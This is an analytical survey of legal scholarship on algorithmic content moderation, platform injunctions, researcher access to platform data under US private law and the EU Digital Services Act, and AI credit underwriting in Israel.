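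Human review might be manageable. In the first quarter of 2022, YouTube removed 3,544,195 videos that its automated systems had flagged. If the public system had reached a different result on 1% of them, reviewers would have had to resolve about 390 conflicts a day. At 10%, there would have been about 3,900 a day, and each might have required knowledge of a particular language and country.

Only a proposed removal starts the process, so it doesn't help a person who wants a platform to take down abuse that the platform has decided to leave up. A platform might also avoid the check by showing a post to very few people instead of removing it. Elkin-Koren and Perel discuss this as a form of moderation, but their procedure applies to content "subject to removal".

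### Self-assessment and contracts

A less demanding approach is to make companies study the risks of their own systems. *The Oversight of Content Moderation by AI* (Nahmias and Perel, 2021) examines impact assessments, in which an organization identifies the harms a system may cause and considers how to reduce them. The proposed US Algorithmic Accountability Act relied on this method. Nahmias and Perel argue that systems with a public purpose, such as making online debate safer, need objective external oversight in addition to self-assessment, because society as a whole bears the harms they cause. The argument is convincing with regard to incentives, since a platform has little reason to look hard for harms that don't affect it. European law has since moved partly in their direction. *Making Systemic Risk Assessments Work* (Eder, 2024) contrasts the United States, where such efforts depend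 on platforms' goodwill, with the European Union, which has made them an obligation. The EU's Digital Services Act also requires very large platforms to pay for independent audits, though a company that pays its auditor may still have some influence over the result.

In *Social Media as Contractual Networks* (2022), Elkin-Koren, the legal scholar Giovanni De Gregorio and Perel look for a way that users could restrain content moderation through contract law. They treat a platform's agreements with its users as a connected network instead of millions of separate bargains. Contracts have the advantage of binding private companies, so a user doesn't have to prove that the platform acted for the state. But the platform writes the terms and can usually change them. Elkin-Koren and Perel later pointed out that, in practice, the machine learning system also determines what the terms permit. A user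 who suspects a breach may therefore have no way to find out which rule the platform applied.

### Livestreaming and the identity of the speaker

Contesting algorithms would leave a post up while two systems' results conflicted, which is hard to accept if the post is a live broadcast of a shooting. *A Speaker-Based Approach to Content Moderation* (Perel, 2025), which Perel wrote without her usual co-author, addresses livestreams. She values them because they let people report events as they happen and are harder to fake with generative AI than other material. But people also use livestreams to broadcast violence, and filters built for recorded videos work less well on them.

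Perel objects that current systems apply the same restrictions to every user and judge the content without considering the speaker. She would use machine learning to adjust the filter to each user's characteristics, including preferences, interests and past online activity. Potentially violent users would face stricter thresholds, and others could face more lenient ones. For instance, a platform might normally cut off a stream when its estimated risk reached 0.8, but use a threshold of 0.6 for a user it considered dangerous and 0.9 for one it considered safe. If these two users filmed the same street fight and each stream scored 0.7, the platform would cut off only the stream from the user it considered dangerous.

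Considering the speaker in moderation is not entirely new. Wiener's *A Speaker-Based Approach to Speech Moderation and First Amendment Analysis* (2020) had already used the term "speaker-based". CDT's *Real Time Threats* (2024) describes platforms that use account behavior and metadata to moderate livestreams, or require a minimum number of followers before a user can stream. A follower minimum is crude, but everyone faces the same rule and can find out whether they meet it, whereas Perel's thresholds would depend on a prediction about what kind of person the user is.

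Such predictions can improve accuracy if past behavior indicates risk, but very few people broadcast violence. Suppose 100 out of 10 million streamers will do so, and a model identifies 90 of them while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else. About 100,000 harmless people would then face the stricter threshold, more than 1,000 for each dangerous person flagged. Most would never notice, since the threshold matters only when a stream looks somewhat risky. But the ten dangerous people the model missed would get a more lenient threshold than they have now. A platform could avoid this by tightening the threshold for some users without loosening it for the rest, but peaceful speakers would then not get the benefit Perel wants for them.

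The errors would probably affect some users more than others. A journalist who often films riots may resemble someone who enjoys them, and if earlier filters removed too many posts by a minority group, its members would have worse records. Elkin-Koren and Perel had cited reports of algorithms targeting Black and Muslim activist organizations. A stricter threshold would cut off more of these users' streams, and the platform might count each interruption as further evidence against them.

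Perel's approach also burdens speakers before they have said anything. It is milder than a ban because the content of the stream still matters. The constitutional rule against prior restraints does not apply to a platform that acts on its own, but if a statute required the thresholds, courts would have to consider that rule as well as their general suspicion of laws that favor some speakers over others. Either way, users would find it much harder to disprove a prediction that they are potentially violent than to dispute what a video shows.

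This proposal seems to be in tension with the one from 2020. In that year, Elkin-Koren and Perel objected that platforms use the same data and predictions to make money and to enforce the law, and they saw a privacy benefit in requiring an enforcement tool to work without data about users. In 2025, Perel proposed moderating content with capabilities similar to those platforms already use to predict which content suits which users. The interests that a platform records to sell advertising would then help determine how freely a user may speak.

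The two positions are compatible if an independent tool makes the prediction from a short list of legally permitted inputs, such as earlier violent streams. Different thresholds for different speakers would also be partly consistent with the 2023 article, since they would end the single tradeoff that Elkin-Koren and Perel criticized. But they would make the system harder to contest. Users could no longer assume that a rule applied to someone else also applies to them, and researchers who submitted test clips from new accounts would learn only how the platform treats new accounts.

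## Court orders, research access and automated credit decisions

### Orders against platforms that have done no wrong

An injunction is a court order to do or stop doing something, and courts can punish anyone bound by it who disobeys. American courts rarely issue one against a company that has broken no law. In *Enjoining Non-Liable Platforms* (2020), Perel argues that courts should sometimes be able to issue injunctions against such platforms, because a platform is often the only party that can stop unlawful material from spreading.

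Perel discusses *Blockowicz v. Williams* (2010), among other cases. A family sued two people over defamatory posts on several websites. The defendants never responded, so the family won by default, and the court ordered the defendants to remove the posts. The posts stayed up, and the consumer complaint site Ripoff Report refused to take them down. Under the federal rules, an injunction binds the parties, their agents, and outsiders who know of it and actively help the parties violate it. The appeals court held that Ripoff Report had merely failed to act, and that its technical ability to remove the posts did not count as helping the defendants violate the injunction. Under Perel's proposal, the family could have obtained an order against Ripoff Report without showing that the site was liable for anything.

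Officials now send platforms informal removal requests, which the platforms are free to refuse. Perel's other proposal is an open statutory procedure in which designated law enforcement agents would apply to a court and prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than the usual civil one, that the material is illegal. A judge would decide and the platform would only carry out the decision, which would answer much of her earlier complaint with Elkin-Koren that platforms act as both police and court. But the procedure would restrain officials only if they had to use it, because an agency that could still send informal requests would probably go to court only when a platform refused.

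Users' main protection is the judge, who can do much less for them when only one side appears. Nobody in *Blockowicz* defended the posts, and an anonymous user who fears exposure may also stay away. The platform could speak for the user but has little reason to pay a lawyer to do so. A workable statute would at least have to make the platform tell the user about the application, and let the user reopen the case later.

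Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act is another obstacle. Under it, a platform is not the publisher of what its users post, and in *Hassell v. Bird* (2018) the California Supreme Court relied on it to free Yelp from an order to remove a defaulting defendant's reviews. Courts are also slow. Perel uses livestreaming to show the limits of notice and takedown, but a judge can hardly rule before a twenty-minute broadcast ends, so an order would mostly help against copies. The Take It Down Act of 2025 avoids this delay for intimate images published without consent. Platforms must remove them within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, without court approval.

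Orders against companies that did nothing wrong are common outside the United States. Hughes, in *Comparative Online Bad Guys*, reports that courts in dozens of jurisdictions have ordered internet providers to block pirate websites, and that more and more of these orders are "dynamic", meaning they also cover new addresses to which a site moves. Israel provided for blocking orders in a 2019 amendment to its copyright law. Elkin-Koren and Perel responded with a Hebrew article whose title translates roughly as "the devil is in the technological details", with a subtitle about the privatization of enforcement. The details matter because blocking a numerical internet address can also block unrelated sites that share it, while blocking a domain name is easy to evade. A dynamic order also requires someone to decide whether a new site is the old one at a new address. If the rightsholder or the provider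 decides, much of the benefit of having a judge is lost.

Perel's *Digital Remedies*, also from 2020, is about the relief that courts grant. According to her CV, she first spoke on the subject in 2018, calling it "technological reliefs", and presented it at workshops for judges in 2019 and 2022.

In the same year, Elkin-Koren, Yifat Nahmias and Perel published *Is it Time to Abolish Safe Harbor?* Its subtitle, "When Rhetoric Clouds Policy Goals", is a criticism of how people conduct that debate. Different goals call for different rules. An injunction can get a particular unlawful post removed without changing the safe harbor, but compensating the victim requires making the platform liable for damages. Abolishing the safe harbor would provide those damages, but it would also strengthen platforms' existing incentive to remove lawful posts.

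### How platforms keep researchers out

Black box tinkering requires little more than an account and some test material. Most other research on platforms requires data, which researchers get by scraping (collecting it from websites automatically) or through an application programming interface (API), which lets outside software request data directly. In *A2D for Researchers in Digital Platforms* (Verfassungsblog, 2024), Elkin-Koren describes how platforms have closed off both. Facebook and Instagram blocked API access after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy misused the personal data of millions of Facebook users. X ended free API access for research. In August 2021, Facebook suspended the accounts of New York University researchers whose volunteers had installed a browser extension that recorded the political ads they saw. *Paving the Way for the Right to Research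 Platform Data* (Iramina, Perel and Elkin-Koren, 2023) describes similar pressure on AlgorithmWatch, which was studying Instagram's newsfeed with data from volunteers.

Contracts also expose researchers to legal risk. Platforms' terms of use commonly forbid scraping, and TikTok's terms for its research API required academics to announce their work in advance, submit it for review before publication and delete certain data afterward. X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that had studied hateful posts on the platform, for scraping in breach of its terms. A federal judge dismissed the suit in 2024, but a small research group may not be able to afford even a case it wins. Journals are also wary of papers based on disputed data, according to Brookings' *6 principles for independent research in a digital world*.

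Data protection law is also a barrier, and platforms may be using it to their advantage. Perel, the legal scholar Ohad Somech and Elkin-Koren analyzed the terms of use of 279 platforms. They found that privacy regulation has helped platforms limit outsiders' access to publicly available data while expanding their own freedom to use the data and share it with partners, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Data enclosure by digital platforms* (2026).

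Terms of use show what a company reserves the right to do, which may differ from what it does. It is also hard to tell from contracts how much of the change is due to privacy law. The ODI, a British institute that promotes open data, links the loss of research access to the growing value of web data. A platform that wants to sell its data has a reason to shut out people who would take it for free, whatever privacy law requires.

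### Remedies in private law

In *Unlocking Platform Data for Research* (2025), Elkin-Koren, Perel and Somech look for remedies that American courts could apply without new legislation. Their main one is copyright preemption, the rule that federal copyright law overrides state laws that create equivalent rights. If a platform sued a researcher for breach of contract over copying a million public posts, the researcher would reply that the copyright in those posts generally belongs to the users, not the platform. Copyright law also leaves raw data, such as the times of the posts, free for anyone to use by design. A contract that forbids all copying therefore gives the platform something like a copyright that Congress never granted, with no exception for fair use.

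The obstacle is *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), in which a federal appeals court enforced a license that restricted the use of telephone listings. The court reasoned that a contract binds only the people who agree to it, whereas copyright binds everyone. Most courts have followed the decision. Elkin-Koren answers that a platform's standard terms apply to anyone who visits and so amount to a right against the world. She draws some hope from a case in which the Second Circuit held that copyright law preempted the lyrics site Genius's contract claims against Google. In *Copyright and Copying Rights* (2023), Rub argues that the Second Circuit was wrong because its approach conflicts with the text and history of the Copyright Act and with the proper relationship between federal intellectual property law and state commercial law.

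Even if the courts side with Elkin-Koren and her colleagues, preemption would protect only part of what researchers do, because a ban on fake accounts does not resemble copyright the way a ban on copying posts does. Preemption also does not block claims under federal law. Authors Alliance's *Anticircumvention Law is Not the Right Solution to Webscraping* (2026) criticizes Google and Reddit for trying to control scraping with the federal ban on circumventing technical locks. If that strategy succeeds, a platform could drop its contract claim and sue for circumvention instead.

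The article's other two remedies are for courts to read contractual bans on data access narrowly and to let researchers use nuisance law. In a 2024 example of narrow reading, Meta sued Bright Data, an Israeli scraping company, and the court found that Meta's terms did not prohibit scraping public pages while logged out. But Meta can redraft its terms, so this argument may work for a researcher only once.

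Nuisance law would let researchers demand that a platform remove technical barriers to public data that nobody owns. This goes further than the other two doctrines, which only defend a researcher against a lawsuit. It is also the hardest to apply, because nuisance traditionally protects the enjoyment of land or a right shared by the public, and the barrier that stops a researcher's scraper also stops spammers. Elkin-Koren, Perel and Somech accept that private law cannot give researchers a positive right to data, and recommend combining private law with regulation.

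### Scraping, privacy and Article 40

Preemption as a defense is no better suited to universities than to data brokers. In 2024 a judge dismissed X's claims against Bright Data, a commercial company, on that ground. That September, Perel hosted a workshop at Tel Aviv University on Bright Data as a "test case" for ethical access to data. On July 2, 2025, she organized another in Amsterdam, "Ethical Data Scraping for Research", where she moderated a discussion of what makes scraping ethical.

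Her work on Israeli law considers the interests of people whose data is scraped. In June 2025 she spoke at the Hebrew University on scraping for research under Israeli privacy law, and Netanya Academic College lists a Hebrew article on the limits that data protection places on scraping public data. Under Israel's privacy statute, using information about a person's private affairs for a purpose other than the one for which it was given is an infringement. Someone who posts publicly about an illness to find other patients is hardly doing so to supply a medical database. A researcher who defeats the platform's contract claim could therefore still face a claim from the user.

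In the EU, researchers can instead request platform data through a regulator. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Since October 29, 2025, when the detailed rules took effect, researchers have been able to apply to a national regulator for data that is not public. They must belong to a research organization, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, publish their results free of charge and show that they can keep the data secure. If the regulator approves, the platform must provide the data, although it can ask for changes to the request to protect security or trade secrets. Elkin-Koren contrasts this right to obtain data with the American defenses, which shield researchers from liability.

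Article 40 gives researchers access to data that they could never scrape, but only to study "systemic risks" in the EU, such as harm to elections or public health, and what platforms do about them. A team using social media posts to detect earthquakes would probably not qualify, because it is not studying a risk that the platform creates. Iramina, Perel and Elkin-Koren criticized this limit in 2023, arguing that the law treats research as a way of overseeing platforms and neglects science for its own sake. They proposed a safe harbor that would, in appropriate circumstances, protect researchers from platforms' claims over access that the Act does not strictly cover.

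A separate provision of Article 40 covers public data, and under it the platforms vet applicants themselves. Tech Policy Press' *In Critical Condition* found that X's application form had 11 required fields, while Meta's had 53 questions, including one about the applicant's date of birth. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for several violations, including obstructing researchers' access to public data. Independent researchers had meanwhile lost one of their main tools, CrowdTangle, which Meta had let outsiders use to follow public posts. Faust and Arnaudo (2025), in *The World's Growing Information Black Box*, note that fact-checkers can no longer use it.

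Privacy is the platforms' best argument against giving researchers access to their data. The data in the Cambridge Analytica scandal came from an academic, Aleksandr Kogan, who had collected it through a quiz app, so a university post does not guarantee good conduct. Platforms also fear liability and damage to their reputation if data leaks. Elkin-Koren replies that these interests are legitimate but that a public agency applying objective standards should weigh them, because platforms also have commercial reasons to refuse. The New York University case supports her. Facebook said it had acted to comply with a privacy order from the Federal Trade Commission, but a senior official at the commission replied that the order did not bar exceptions for good-faith research.

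Platforms have weaker standing to object because they already share data with their partners, but that doesn't help a user whose posts leak from a university server. Article 40 protects that user better than the private law remedies do, because someone checks the researcher's security before the platform shares the data. A safe harbor could require similar safeguards without limiting the topic of the research. Another option is to limit the data. In *Why Independent Researchers Need Better Access to Platform Data*, Hendrix (2025) reports on a Knight-Georgetown Institute proposal to open up only the public data with the greatest influence on civic life. This would protect most private individuals but would be of little use to a scientist looking for signs of an epidemic in ordinary people's posts.

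### Credit scores and discrimination

Perel's work with Ruth Plato-Shinar, a banking law scholar at Netanya, applies similar concerns to lenders. Before a lender grants a loan and sets the interest rate, it estimates the risk that the customer will not repay, which is called underwriting. In *Algorithmic Credit Underwriting in Israel*, Plato-Shinar and Perel (2022) observe that more and more Israeli lenders are no longer satisfied with the national credit database at the Bank of Israel and use AI to weigh a huge range of information, some of it not financial. They see gains in accuracy and efficiency but also a real risk of discrimination against disadvantaged groups, partly because of the data used to build the models.

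A credit model can discriminate by ethnicity even if ethnicity isn't in its data. Suppose two applicants have the same income and have never missed a payment, and the lender rejects anyone whose predicted risk of default is above 6%. One lives in a Jewish town where 4% of past borrowers defaulted, and the other in an Arab town where 8% did, partly because lenders used to charge higher rates there, which made the loans harder to repay. If the model gives enough weight to the town, the lender will accept the first applicant and reject the second, who then has no chance to build a record that would correct the prediction. Removing the town from the data may not help, because shopping habits or phone data can reveal much the same thing.

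Such a model may still predict defaults better than a loan officer does, and it can help people without a conventional credit history. Perel and Plato-Shinar's *AI in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2024), which proposes regulation, says the benefits include wider access to credit, smaller social gaps, and more competition and innovation. It also identifies the risks of bias, errors, and harm to privacy and personal autonomy. A ban would give up the benefits, while leaving the matter to lenders would put the risks on customers who cannot see how the model scored them.

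In *Privacy, Control and Oversight in the Age of Big Data* (2019), Perel had already argued that private bodies should have to give reasons for algorithmic decisions about people, including decisions on loans. She based this duty on a view of privacy as control over one's information. Reasons would help a customer whose file contains a mistake. They are less useful against indirect discrimination, because an applicant who learns that "spending pattern" lowered their score cannot tell whether the same factor lowers the scores of Arab applicants in general. A regulator would have to compare results across groups to find that out, and the regulator or the lender would need to know each applicant's group, which is itself sensitive information.

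Israeli regulators have since addressed the subject. An interministerial team published its final report, *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial Sector*, in December 2025. The team's general approach is to encourage innovation while dealing with the risks. A presentation of its recommendations lists explainability, human involvement, disclosure to customers, and bias and discrimination among the sector-wide issues, and treats bank credit as a separate field.
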